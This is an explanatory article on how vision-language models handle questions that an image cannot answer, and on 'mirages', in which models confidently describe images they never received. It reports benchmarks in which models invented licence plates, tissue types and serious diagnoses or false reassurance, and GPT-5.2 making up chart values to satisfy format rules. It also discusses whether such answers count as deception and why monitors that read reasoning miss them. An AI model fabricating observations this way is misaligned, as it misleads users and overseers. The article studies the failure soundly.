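# Whether language models reason correctly about what a screenshot or photograph cannot show

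## What can a photograph or screenshot leave out?

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. Most designs connect two neural networks, a visual encoder and a language model. The encoder turns the image into a list of numerical vectors, and a small connecting module converts those vectors into the form in which the language model receives words. The language model then produces its answer one fragment of text at a time, as any chatbot does. People use these models to ask about a rash, a fuse box, a plate of leftovers or a picture from the news. Software agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing also depend on them, and often have little information except a series of screenshots.

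In all of these uses, the question is about a situation that the image only partly records. A photograph shows a three-dimensional scene in two dimensions, from one position at one moment. A screenshot shows what some programs drew on the display, but leaves out most of what is in the computer's memory and files. A model can read everything in the image correctly and still answer wrongly because the image doesn't contain enough information.

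### When an image settles a question

Situations that differ in important ways can produce the same photograph or screenshot. A question can be answered from an image if the answer is the same in every plausible situation that could have produced the image. Otherwise, even a viewer with perfect eyesight can't determine the answer from the image alone.

In the late 1980s, Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, built a logic of possible worlds to express what a viewer cannot know because objects block the view or fine detail is lost. He returned to the problem in *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (2021). More recently, Wang, Zhang and colleagues used a version of this idea in *Seeing Parts, Reasoning about Worlds* (2026). They call a claim true if it holds in every complete world compatible with the image, false if it holds in none, and "non-identifiable" otherwise.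 Their standard case is a tabletop with two visible objects of one kind and a larger object that blocks part of the surface. The image supports "at least two" but not "exactly two", because a third could be hidden behind the larger object.

It is easier to prove that an image is not enough to answer a question than to prove that it is. Wang and colleagues rendered 4,800 groups of three tabletop scenes. The scenes in each group look identical from one camera, in both colour and depth, and differ only in what an obstacle hides. If the correct answer differs between any two of them, the image they share is not enough to answer the question. The same answer in all three would be only weak evidence that the image is enough, because another scene that looks identical could have a different answer.

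The definition needs the word "plausible". A sufficiently elaborate stage set can imitate any room, so without that word almost nothing would be answerable. Under Wang and colleagues' physical rule, a hidden area leaves the count open only if another object of that kind would fit there. A narrow strip can hide a pen but not a laptop, so one image may settle the number of laptops but not the number of pens. Tripathi (2026), in *VB*, a set of test questions about what photographs show, relies on what a careful human would conclude with reasonable confidence. This human standard is probably the only workable one for everyday photographs, but it means that whether a question is answerable depends on who is looking. Davis acknowledges this problem, saying that he cannot name a tree from its trunk but somebody else perhaps could.

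Small changes of wording can also change whether a photograph can answer a question. Tripathi distinguishes "visible" from "present". If a laundry basket is outside the frame, the photograph shows that the basket isn't visible but not whether the room contains one.

### A photograph of a wall socket

Suppose somebody has switched off a circuit breaker, is about to unscrew a wall socket, and sends a model a photograph of it with the question "Is this live?" The socket has no indicator light and nothing is plugged in. Bayes' rule gives the odds after seeing the photograph:

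P(live | photo) / P(dead | photo) = [P(photo | live) / P(photo | dead)] × [P(live) / P(dead)]

The first factor on the right is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable this photograph is if the socket is live than if it is dead. A live socket and a dead one look the same, so the ratio is 1 and the photograph does not change the odds. If, for illustration, people in this position have switched off the wrong breaker one time in ten, the probability that the socket is live is 10% both before and after the photograph. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) gives the general quantity as the information an image carries about the answer once the question is known, which is zero for this question and photographs of this kind.

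If the photograph showed an unlit lamp plugged into the socket, the likelihood ratio for a live socket would fall below 1, because a plugged-in lamp is more likely to be dark when the socket is dead. The photograph would then be evidence that the socket is dead, but it wouldn't settle the question, since the bulb may have failed or the lamp's own switch may be off. An image that fails to settle a question can therefore be anything from worthless to nearly decisive, and a good answer reflects how strong the evidence is.

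Electrical safety rules don't rely on appearance to establish whether a part is live. The Code of Federal Regulations, in *Selection and use of work practices* (2022), requires American employers to treat disconnected parts as energized until somebody has locked or tagged the circuit. A qualified person must also test the parts with equipment before anyone works on them as de-energized. *Work near electricity*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, warns against inferring a cable's voltage from its colour, so a photograph that shows the colour doesn't establish the voltage.

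Screenshots can leave out information in the same way. If a word processor shows whether automatic backup is on only in a closed menu, its main window looks the same whether backup is on or off, and the likelihood ratio is again 1. Such cases are easy to produce in real software. *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) describes 800 pairs of situations in Android applications in which the screen and the next action are the same but the correct result differs, for example because "paste" inserts whatever the user copied earlier. *Tactile* (2026) goes further, claiming that rendered screens usually do not show whether a control is enabled, selected or expanded. That seems a little strong, since many programs grey out a disabled button, but a model cannot count on every program doing so.

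### The kinds of gap

Sometimes an upload fails and the model receives only the question, such as "What does this scan show?" If it replies with a confident description of an image that nobody supplied, that description is called a mirage. Ahmed and colleagues treat a genuine image of the wrong thing, such as a misrouted scan or an out-of-date screenshot, as a closely related problem. They consider it more dangerous because the model's reply looks just like its reply to the right image.

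More often, the image is the right one, but the evidence is hidden or out of frame. Davis examines a photograph of a picnic in which nobody can tell whether the plastic pitcher with the red lid contains lemonade, or what is casting the shadow at the front edge of the blanket.

Evidence can also be in full view and misleading. In *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) place two identical chairs in a simulated room and move the camera towards one of them, which then looks bigger. If the chairs differ in size, the smaller one can take up more of the picture. This gap fits the definition less neatly than the others because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the true relation between the objects can sometimes be worked out, for instance from the geometry of a floor on which both stand. The image may then be enough to answer the question, even though the obvious answer is wrong.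 They therefore count the physically true answer as correct and record an abstention separately, as a cautious reply.

A picture may be too poor in quality to answer a question about it. The best-known collection of such images is VizWiz, which consists of photographs that blind people took with a phone and the questions they asked about them. Davis reports that 28% of its questions are unanswerable, though that share also includes recordings that cut off the start of the question and pictures that missed their subject. The photographer needs to know whether to hold the camera steadier or point it somewhere else, so *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems* (2020) presents a system that predicts whether a question is unanswerable because the picture is unrecognizable or because the picture is clear but leaves out the thing asked about.

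Some facts are not visual. Davis gives the example of whether a woman at the picnic has perfect pitch, which a better photograph would not reveal. Other examples are the smell of milk, the heat of a pan, how long a dish has been out of the refrigerator and the result of a laboratory test. An image may contain hints about these, such as steam or a date on a carton, but confirming them takes another sense, a record or an instrument.

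An image cannot show what has changed since it was taken. A photograph of a cooker with every knob at "off" is evidence only about the moment it was taken. On a computer, even a delay of a second or less can matter. Pillai, Nayak and Chen (2026), in *Desktop-Delta Bench*, note that the program's drawing, the screen capture and the model's reply are not synchronised, so an agent may act on a screen that no longer exists. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) attributes 88 of 335 failures to screen evidence that did not match the live interface. Only some of these mismatches came from delay. One program, for example, always gave its model a display size of 1920 by 1080 pixels, whatever the real size.

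Finally, the image's origin may be unknown. Clothes and cars at the picnic might reveal the decade, but not the date, the town or the photographer, which together make up a photograph's provenance. A caption can supply all three, but it is a separate claim, and the picture would look the same if that claim were false.

A question with a false premise is not another case of missing information, though it can look like one. If a model is asked what colour the horse in the picnic picture is, it has all the evidence it needs, because the picture shows no horse. Davis recommends denying the premise and, where possible, clearing up whatever caused the confusion.

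### Sound responses

When the image settles the question, the model should answer it. Often the image settles only a weaker question, and the model should then give the weaker answer. Wang and colleagues ask for the strongest conclusion that holds in every situation consistent with the image. By that standard, if an image shows two objects and could be hiding more, "at least two" is a better answer than "two" or "I cannot tell".

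The model could also answer conditionally. It could say that the socket is dead if a voltage tester that has just worked on a known live socket detects no voltage, and that the user should treat it as live until that test is done. The tester has to be tried on a live socket first because HSE wants the person checking to be sure that the equipment and method work.

A model can also abstain, declining to answer because the evidence is insufficient and ideally stating what is missing. Davis distinguishes "I don't think it's possible to tell", for questions nobody could answer from the image, from "I can't judge", for questions a more expert viewer might be able to answer. A user who gets the first reply needs other evidence, while one who gets the second could show the same picture to a specialist.

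Better still, the model can ask for a specific further observation. Tripathi has models name the reason a claim is not visible, because each reason has its own remedy: remove the obstruction, change the viewpoint, move closer, add light, or gather context. In Wang and colleagues' account, another view can rule out possible worlds but never add any, and a repeated or irrelevant view rules out none. In 92.5% of the cases they recorded from their prepared scenes, one view from a new angle cut the three candidate worlds to one, but they had designed the scenes so that a new angle would help. For the socket, a photograph of a tester's display while its probes are inserted might rule something out, but a second photograph of the socket alone would not, whatever the angle.

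A system that can act has a fifth option, which is to get the evidence itself. Davis imagines a robot at the picnic that moves its camera, shifts whatever is in the way, waits for people to stand up, or asks them to. An agent in a word processor can open the menu and read the backup setting. The best response depends on how much effort the observation takes and how much harm an error could do, which ranges from none for a guess about lemonade to a possible death for a guess about wiring.

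### Confidence, calibration and over-abstention

A model can report its confidence and let the user decide, but that may not be enough. Tripathi defines confidence as the probability a model gives that its own answer is correct. Calibration is how closely this stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. For example, a calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence.

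Good calibration is useful, but it does not show that the image contributed anything to the answer. With the illustrative one-in-ten chance that the socket is live, a model that answered "dead, 90% confident" to every such photograph would be perfectly calibrated over many cases without using any information from the photographs. *Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability* (2026) distinguishes confidence, which is how strongly a model favours its answer, from answerability, which is whether the evidence is sufficient for one. A user about to touch the wires needs to know both that the risk is 10% and that the photograph did nothing to reduce it.

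A model can also err by declining to answer a question that the image does settle, which is called over-abstention. A model that declined every question would never make a false statement but would be useless, so the rate of abstention on unanswerable questions means little by itself. Ahmed and colleagues measured abstention on both answerable and unanswerable questions. After they trained models to decline when the image was blank or wrong, one model also declined between 3.5% and 25% of the time when the correct image was present, depending on the training run. A 25% rate would be hard to accept in most products.

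### Misreading what is plainly visible

Vision-language models also make mistakes about things in clear view, such as miscounting, misreading labels and confusing left with right. *Seeing is not Enough* (2026) divides these errors into perceptual failures, in which the model does not extract the detail it needs to answer the question, and process failures, in which it extracts the detail but gives an answer that does not follow from it. In both cases the image contains the needed detail, so a better model could answer correctly from the same image.

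A model cannot determine the state of a circuit from a picture of a plastic faceplate, however well it sees or reasons. For this reason, Wang and colleagues distinguish a model's uncertainty, which can shrink as the model improves, from the indeterminacy of the evidence, which does not. It is hard to tell from a single wrong answer which problem is involved. A model that reports "exactly two" cups may have overlooked a third in plain view, or it may have ignored the space behind the box. One way to find out is to remove the box and ask again. If the model then counts every cup correctly, it could see well enough, and it probably erred earlier by assuming that the visible cups were the only ones.

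## What do models say when no image was supplied?

If a photograph of a mole fails to upload and the chatbot receives only the question "Does this look dangerous?", even an expert could not justify a description of the mole. The sound reply is to say that no image arrived and ask the user to send it again. This is easy to say and takes the user little effort to act on.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes other ways an image can go missing. A user can forget to attach the file. A program that calls the model can leave the image out of its request. In a system built from several models, one model can pass a question to another without the scan the question refers to. Nothing crashes, because a text-only request is valid. The model replies as usual, and unless the reply mentions the missing image, people have little reason to suspect a fault.

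When a model describes a photo it never received, the user may catch the mistake if the reply describes a mole unlike the one on their phone. A user who receives only a diagnosis has much less to check against the photo, and a program that stores the answer in a database doesn't check it at all. Asadi and colleagues worry that an invented finding could pass between systems and end up in reports or clinical decisions. They do not estimate how often images go missing in practice, so their experiments don't show how many people this affects.

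### Two hundred questions and no pictures

To measure the behaviour, Asadi and colleagues wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions about pictures that they never attached. It has ten questions in each of 20 categories, including X-rays, skin lesions, birds, circuit diagrams, paintings, satellite views and licence plates. They sent each question without any instructions and didn't mention that the image was missing. Some questions, such as one about the phase of the moon, made sense without a picture, so they added a sentence telling the model to answer from the image.

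The models included OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and variants of these. On average, they confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time. Newer versions of a model sometimes did so more often than older ones.

The replies are specific. When asked for the number on a licence plate, Gemini 3 Pro gave "BYR 3342" and added that the plate was from Texas. It reported exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, and each listed structures that supposedly identified the tissue. When asked for the language of a newspaper, Gemini 3 Pro answered Spanish and named two mastheads, but on a lower reasoning setting it answered Chinese and quoted phrases from the text. These contradictions make it unlikely that the models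 were recalling a well-known picture that usually accompanies the question.

Asadi and colleagues use the term "mirage" for cases in which a model invents an image it was never given. They distinguish this from the more familiar hallucination, in which a model adds false details to something real, for example by mentioning a dog in a photograph of an empty park. They also found that models answered many standard test questions correctly without the images, so a correct answer does not prove that the model received an image.

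The researchers got the 60% figure by having GPT-5 check whether each reply mentioned a missing image or a need for one, and counting every reply it didn't flag as a mirage. This is broader than their definition, which requires a description of something that isn't there. If a model declined to diagnose for safety reasons or gave only general advice, its reply would count as a mirage unless it mentioned the image. GPT-5's instructions were also inconsistent about whether to flag a reply that only hedged, and the researchers don't report checking its verdicts against a human reader's. The replies they print are such clear mirages that the effect is probably real, even if these weaknesses change the rate.

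The set is also small, at 200 questions, so the sampling error on a 60% rate for one model is about seven percentage points in either direction. Each category has ten questions, so a single reply moves a model's category score by ten points, and showing that a model is worse on birds than on paintings would take more data. The results also describe models from 2025, and companies have released several generations since. Anthropic's *Announcements* page, for example, dates Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 to November 2026.

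### Instructions that assume an image

Asadi and colleagues repeated the experiment with an instruction of a kind common in tests of these models. It described the model as a helpful vision-language assistant and told it to "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data." Most of the models then answered confidently between 90% and 100% of the time, although there was no image. The rate rose in all but one of the models that reasoned at length before answering. A plausible explanation is that the instruction implies that there is an image, and the models answer as if there were one.

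Models reported the missing image more often in the companies' own chat applications than through the application programming interface (API), which other software uses to send requests to a model. Asadi and colleagues infer that the companies have added safeguards to the applications. If so, the safeguards are fragile, because when the researchers put the line "Number of attachments: 1" before the question, models in the applications failed to report the missing image about as often as they did through the API. The same line made this failure more common through the API.

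That false line partly excuses a model for assuming there was an image. But the researchers chose it because real software adds similar lines to requests that contain images. If a program counts the attachments before the upload fails, the model will receive the false line but no image. People who use a small company's health app, which reaches the model through the API, may therefore be more likely to encounter this problem than people who use the model maker's own chatbot.

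### The lean towards serious diagnoses

Asadi and colleagues tested what a model invents when asked about a medical image it hasn't been given. They asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe an image and give a final diagnosis, but attached no image. Each request named one of five types of image: a skin mole, an electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity), a brain MRI, a chest X-ray or a pathology image (tissue seen under a microscope). They sent each request 200 times, for a total of 1,000 replies, and changed only the random seed, a number that determines how chance affects the model's choice of words.

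"Normal" and replies that gave no diagnosis were among the most common outcomes, but in all five fields, diagnoses of disease together outnumbered them. The most frequent diagnoses included melanoma, carcinoma and ST-elevation myocardial infarction, a kind of heart attack that needs treatment within hours. If someone's electrocardiogram failed to upload, the model could therefore tell them that they are having a heart attack.

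The experiment is good evidence of what diagnoses Gemini invents but poor evidence of how often it invents them. The "no diagnosis" category combined replies that mentioned the missing image with safety refusals and empty replies, so it doesn't show how often Gemini detected that there was no image. The experiment tested only one model, and asking for a "final diagnosis" may have made it more likely to name a disease. Whether the lean toward serious diseases is a bias depends on what it is compared with. Most moles are harmless, but doctors have more reason to publish pictures of the ones that are not, and models learn from what people publish. Asadi and colleagues do not compare the invented diagnoses with how often these diseases occur among people who send such images.

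Models also give false reassurance. In Phantom-0, GPT-5 wrote a radiology-style report on a chest X-ray that didn't exist and concluded that it showed no acute abnormality. This may well be more dangerous than a false alarm. A patient wrongly told that a mole is melanoma will probably show it to a doctor, who can see that it is harmless, but a patient told that an X-ray is clear may do nothing further.

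### OpenAI's test with missing charts

OpenAI tested for the same failure by removing all the charts from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers, and asking the questions anyway. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI classified 87% of the replies from o3, an earlier reasoning model, as deceptive, against 9% for gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking on requests that were missing essential content, such as images, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them.

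The figures in OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published with GPT-5.2 in December, are much worse. This time OpenAI gave separate results for questions with strict and lenient requirements for the answer's format.

| Model | Output requirements | Rate | What OpenAI counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Not separated | 87% | Replies classified as deceptive | OpenAI, August 2025 |
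| gpt-5-thinking | Not separated | 9% | Replies classified as deceptive | OpenAI, August 2025 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | Strict | 34.3% | Attempts to answer | OpenAI, December 2025 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | Lenient | 34.1% | Attempts to answer | OpenAI, December 2025 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | Strict | 88.8% | Attempts to answer | OpenAI, December 2025 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | Lenient | 54% | Attempts to answer | OpenAI, December 2025 |

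The increase from 9% for GPT-5 to 34% for GPT-5.1 is hard to interpret because OpenAI described the measure differently in the two reports. The difference matters because a model that admits it has no chart and then guesses has attempted an answer but has hardly deceived anyone. The comparison between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 is more reliable, since both figures come from the same report and use the same measure.

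OpenAI attributes the rise partly to strict output requirements, such as "Only output an integer". A model given this instruction without the chart can't report that the chart is missing unless it disobeys, so it must either disobey or make up a number. OpenAI concludes that GPT-5.2 prioritized following the instruction.

The explanation covers only part of the rise. The rate went up by 54.5 percentage points under strict requirements, but it also went up by 20 points under lenient ones, where the model was freer to object. If the two groups of questions are otherwise alike, which OpenAI does not state, the format accounts for a little under two thirds of the increase under strict requirements, and something else about GPT-5.2 accounts for the rest. A strict format also does not force a model to invent an answer. GPT-5.1 did not try to answer about two thirds of the time under either kind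 of requirement, so it was evidently able to break the format when it had nothing to report.

The 88.8% is relevant beyond the test because the strict questions may resemble automated use more closely than the lenient ones do. Software that calls a model often requires an answer in a fixed form, because the next program can't read anything else. If an accounting program needs a number and receives a sentence about a missing invoice, it will probably raise an error and somebody will investigate, but it will record an invented number.

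Several differences may explain why GPT-5's rate of 9% is so far below the Phantom-0 average of more than 60%. The Phantom-0 average covers several companies' models, and most of the questions were not about charts. OpenAI had also trained gpt-5-thinking for this situation, while Asadi and colleagues included variants of the GPT models with reasoning switched off. A low rate on one kind of missing image, with one setting, may not carry over to others.

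General measures of honesty can also improve while missing-image results get worse. In samples of ordinary ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI found deception in 7.7% of GPT-5.1's replies and 1.6% of GPT-5.2's, even though GPT-5.2 did worse when a chart was missing. When OpenAI asked questions that required web browsing and made the browsing tool return errors, the rate was nearly the same for both models (9.4% for GPT-5.1 and 9.1% for GPT-5.2). The browsing results may not have worsened like the missing-chart results because a broken tool returns an error message that the model can read, while a missing image produces no message.

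An average over ordinary conversations is a poor substitute for a missing-image test. If images go missing in only a small fraction of conversations, a model could get much worse at noticing this without much effect on the average. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimates deception in conversations typical of real use, but the accompanying discussion does not mention the chart test. OpenAI does report a related weakness in text conversations about health, where GPT-5.4 asked for context much less than GPT-5.2 did and performed worse when information might be missing.

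### Anthropic's test of missing context

Anthropic has a broader test for what it calls input hallucinations, in which its model Claude misrepresents what it has to work with. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, the test has two sets of 500 prompts. One set contains requests that need tools Claude doesn't have, such as database access. The other contains prompts that refer to missing context, such as an absent attachment or an unfilled template placeholder.

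The summary does not specify whether any of the absent attachments are images, so Anthropic's rates can't fairly be compared with OpenAI's. A missing contract and a missing X-ray may look much the same to a model that receives neither. An unfilled placeholder is probably easier to notice, though, because the prompt contains the words "insert contract here".

*Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026), a news article, reports a figure of 89.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 on prompts about unavailable tools. The publisher had not independently verified Anthropic's results, and the figure is not evidence about missing attachments or images.

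Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 has three headings under honesty: factual hallucinations, uncritical reporting of flawed results, and MASK, a test of whether a model stays honest under pressure. None is specifically about missing context. The report also includes CharXiv's chart questions among its capability tests, with the charts present. A company that already runs these questions could rerun them without the charts with little extra work, but it would still need a reliable way to classify the replies.

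### Whether these answers are deceptive

OpenAI reports its missing-chart results under the heading of deception, which it defines as misrepresenting the model's internal reasoning or actions in the reply. The definition makes sense for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. If those steps include "I have no chart" but the reply gives a value as though the model had read it from a chart, the reply is deceptive by this definition.

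But the reasoning steps may describe a chart that doesn't exist, in which case the reply represents the reasoning faithfully and the error lies in the reasoning. Asadi and colleagues repeatedly found models' written reasoning describing invented pictures, and it looked no different from reasoning about real ones. They also found that GPT-5.1 usually scored lower on standard test questions when they told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess. This suggests that the model had not been knowingly guessing before, since the announcement should then have made little difference. The researchers acknowledge that they infer this from behaviour and have not identified the mechanism inside the model.

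The second half of OpenAI's definition of deception, which covers misrepresented actions, arguably applies to almost every mirage. Many of the replies to Phantom-0 opened with a phrase such as "Based on the image provided", which implies that the model had examined an image when it had not. But the same reading would also make a deceiver of a person who sincerely misremembers seeing something, and most people don't use the word that way.

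GPT-5.2's results suggest that some of the answers come closer to deception than others. The model attempted far more answers when the format left no room to object, so in some of those cases it probably could have recognised that the chart was missing and gave a number anyway. Anyone who reads a bare "7" will assume that the model looked at an image, even though the answer makes no false statement about one. OpenAI's December measure counts any attempt to answer, whatever the reasoning, so it does not separate these cases from sincere mistakes. "Mirage" seems the better general term because it applies whether or not the model recognised that the image was missing.

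The distinction affects which errors a company can detect. OpenAI's figures for ordinary traffic come from automated monitors that read the model's reasoning. Such a monitor should easily catch a model that mentions in its reasoning that the chart is missing but hides this in its answer. If the reasoning instead describes axes, labels and a rising curve, the monitor will find nothing wrong unless it also checks whether the request contained an image.

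## Do models notice when the image does not show the answer?

A model could in principle detect a missing image just by checking whether the request contains one. The task is harder when the image is there but what the user asked about is hidden behind a cupboard, too small to read, or not something a camera records. The model then has to work out what evidence the question needs and notice that the image lacks it.

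Researchers have had real examples of unanswerable questions about images since the 2018 release of VizWiz, a collection of blind people's photographs and questions. Those questions were unanswerable by accident, but later collections, including UNK-VQA (2023) and *TUBench* (2024), contain questions that researchers made unanswerable on purpose. *VisionTrap* (Saadat, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) describes UNK-VQA as a set of images altered until the questions no longer had an answer. It also argues that many earlier unanswerable questions were too easy to spot. If the question is "What color is the apple?" and the picture contains no apple, the mismatch makes it obvious that the question can't be answered.

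### Pictures of impossible things

Saadat and colleagues tried to write questions that sound answerable. They collected 300 pictures of things that do not exist, such as surreal scenes, animals fused with objects, and figures from myth or fiction, and wrote five questions about each. One picture shows a robotic horse, and the question is what it consumes to keep its machinery running. No other photograph could answer this because the horse does not exist, so the set measures something slightly different from whether a model notices that a fact is outside the picture.

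Four models answered the questions, both with and without four wrong answers to choose from. In either version, the model could reply "5" to say that the question had no answer. When the wrong answers were listed, GPT-4o abstained on 48–74% of the questions, depending on the type of picture, and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 15–29%. Without them, GPT-4o abstained on 69–93% and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 47–70%. LLaVA 7B, a small model that anyone can download, went from almost never abstaining to abstaining at least 95% of the time.

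LLaVA also abstained on 97% of ordinary questions that did have answers, in a sample of 1,000, so its high score is weak evidence that it recognises unanswerable ones. The prompt may partly explain this. The version without answer options, as Saadat and colleagues print it, still includes an instruction to write an option number, and the only number it mentions is 5. A model that followed this instruction would write 5 and appear to abstain every time. The scoring is also odd. One model justified its choice of answer with "Goldfish do not have dreams that can be decoded", and this counts as a failure to recognise an unanswerable question, although rejecting the premise is a very good reply.

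### Furniture in the way

SpatialUncertain, a test by Zhang and colleagues, uses questions that do have a true answer. They furnished 240 virtual rooms and varied what the camera could see, either by putting furniture in front of the target object or by moving the camera. The simulator stores the size and position of every object, so the correct answers can be calculated from geometry. Seven reviewers checked the candidates and discarded about a third.

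Suppose, for illustration, that the target is an ottoman and the obstacle is an armchair. The computer draws the room with and without the armchair and counts the ottoman's pixels each time:

visible fraction = ottoman pixels with the armchair in place / ottoman pixels with the armchair removed

If 2,400 of the ottoman's 8,000 pixels still show, its visible fraction is 0.3 and it counts as partly hidden. The reviewers kept a question about a partly hidden ottoman only if a person could still answer it reliably from the picture. Below 0.05, the ottoman counts as fully hidden. The question of whether it is visible still has a definite answer, but questions about its position, distance and size do not, and the model should answer those with "Cannot determine".

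To create misleading views, Zhang and colleagues moved the camera towards one of two similar objects. For example, one painting might be 60 cm wide and another 80 cm. When the camera is close to the narrower painting, that painting might span 300 pixels and the wider one 240. The ratio of the smaller object's apparent width to the larger one's is then 300/240, or 1.25. Any ratio above 1 means that the smaller object looks larger. The right answer to "Which is wider?" is still the 80 cm painting. In other pairs, the objects are identical, so the right answer is that they are the same size.

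The test has 5,928 questions about rooms with and without obstacles, 627 about misleading views, and 718 control questions about views taken roughly the same distance from both objects. The table gives the results in percent. Abstention recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. Abstention precision is the share of its abstentions that were on unanswerable questions.

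| Model | Hidden objects: answerable questions right | Hidden objects: abstention recall | Hidden objects: abstention precision | Misleading views: gave true relation | Misleading views: abstained | Misleading views: followed appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.6 | 42.0 | 45.3 | 3.8 | 27.1 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 52.0 | 45.5 | 50.4 | 22.8 | 16.4 | 55.2 |
| InternVL3-8B | 62.9 | 8.3 | 54.0 | 29.0 | 0.8 | 65.7 |
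| GPT-4o | 43.7 | 63.6 | 41.9 | 15.0 | 38.3 | 35.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 66.2 | 8.4 | 62.9 | 26.6 | 8.9 | 63.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.0 | 21.1 | 52.5 | 15.6 | 16.7 | 61.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.8 | 49.4 | 50.7 | 32.5 | 4.8 | 57.7 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 63.3 | 51.4 | 61.8 | 22.6 | 6.2 | 68.4 |

No model exceeded 55% on both precision and recall. GPT-4o abstained on the most unanswerable questions, but more than half of its abstentions were on questions that could be answered from the image. GPT-5-mini rarely abstained, and it gave a definite answer to more than nine in ten questions about objects it could not see. Gemini 3.0 Flash came closest to doing well on both measures.

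Abstention on hidden objects was still far from random. Only 22% of these questions were unanswerable, so a model that abstained by tossing a coin would have a precision of about 22%, and all eight models did much better. They also did well when asked only whether the object was visible. It seems that they can often tell that the ottoman is out of sight but still answer a question about its size.

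The models showed less sign of recognizing misleading views. These views made up 46.6% of the size questions and 46.8% of the questions GPT-4o abstained on, so its frequent abstentions probably reflected a general reluctance to compare sizes. A model does not have to abstain on misleading views, but answering from the apparent sizes is plainly an error. Six of the models answered between 66% and 71% of the control questions correctly but gave the true relation for only 16% to 33% of the misleading views. The other two, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, also did badly on the controls, so their low scores on misleading views are weaker evidence that the views misled them.

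A model can be less likely to abstain when it is given a misleading image than when it is given no image. In a sample of 300 of these questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained 79% of the time when Zhang and colleagues removed the image and 7% of the time when the misleading image was present. It gave the answer that matched the misleading appearance about as often with answer options (53%) as without them (51%), which is some evidence that the multiple-choice format did not cause the error.

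The rooms are synthetic, so Zhang and colleagues also tested 35 pairs of real objects, using images from online apartment tours and their own photographs. They showed each pair from two positions, one nearer to each object. If a model picks the left lamp as bigger in one photograph and the right lamp in the other, at least one answer is wrong, whatever the lamps' real sizes. GPT-5-mini gave contradictory answers on 30 pairs and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 23, always choosing the object that looked larger. The sample is small and leaves out pairs that looked like matched sets, but the error clearly also occurs with images of real objects.

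### Doubting a view and choosing a better one

A person who suspects that a photograph is misleading can ask for another taken from a different place. Zhang and colleagues split this skill into two tasks. In the simpler one, they showed a model five views of the same pair of objects and asked which view was best for judging their size. GPT-5.4 chose correctly 70.9% of the time and GPT-5-mini 53.7%, compared with 20% for random guessing.

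In the two-stage task, the model first sees only a misleading view. If it gives the true relation, it gets the point. If it abstains, it sees the five views and gets the point if it chooses the good one. If it answers by appearance, it gets no point and the task ends. GPT-5.4 scored 28.5%, slightly below the 30% that Zhang and colleagues calculate for random guessing. GPT-5-mini did best, with 34.1%.

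The published figures imply that GPT-5.4 went wrong by abstaining too seldom, since it usually chose a good view when it did abstain. It gave the true relation for 15.6% of the views, so the remaining 12.9 points of its score must have come from abstaining and then choosing well. It abstained on 16.7% of the views, which means it chose a good view in about three quarters of those cases.

However, a model loses no points for doubting indiscriminately, because every view in the first stage is misleading. GPT-5.4 could have scored about 71% by always abstaining. Two of the reported scores also can't be right. Zhang and colleagues give Qwen2.5-VL-32B 3.8% and InternVL3-8B 0.0%, but true answers in the first stage alone should have earned these models 22.8% and 29.0%.

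### A room number behind an obstacle

Tripathi tested a related skill with photographs of dormitories and streets around New York University. The test, VB, consists of 100 groups of questions, each built from two photographs and two wordings. In one group, something blocks a room number in the first photograph, so the answer to "Is the room number clearly visible in this photo?" is no. The answer becomes yes if the photograph is swapped for one of the same scene with the number in view, or if the question is reversed to something like "Is the room number hidden?" Making both changes brings the answer back to no.

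The two photographs are nearly identical, so a model that goes by the general look of a corridor will give the same answer to both and get one wrong. Tripathi physically changed the scenes and photographed them again, so there are no traces of digital editing for a model to detect.

He tested nine models on all four combinations but left the fourth out of the main score, leaving 300 scored questions per model. GPT-4o abstained on 16 and was right on 83% of the rest. GPT-5 abstained on 78 and was right on 85% of the rest, while Gemini 3.1 Pro abstained on 14 and was right on 80%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 68%, and the weakest model, InternVL3-8B, scored 55%. These scores are less impressive than they look, because the correct answer is yes in two of the three scored combinations, so a model that always answered yes would get 67%.

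The paired photographs are more informative. Tripathi took the groups in which a model had judged the first photograph correctly and checked whether it also judged the changed one correctly. GPT-4o did in 80% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 66%, so in about a third of its groups Gemini failed to confirm that something was visible after it had come into view. When he reversed the question's wording instead of changing the photograph, the figures were 89% and 87%. Six of the nine models did better on the reversed question than on the new photograph.

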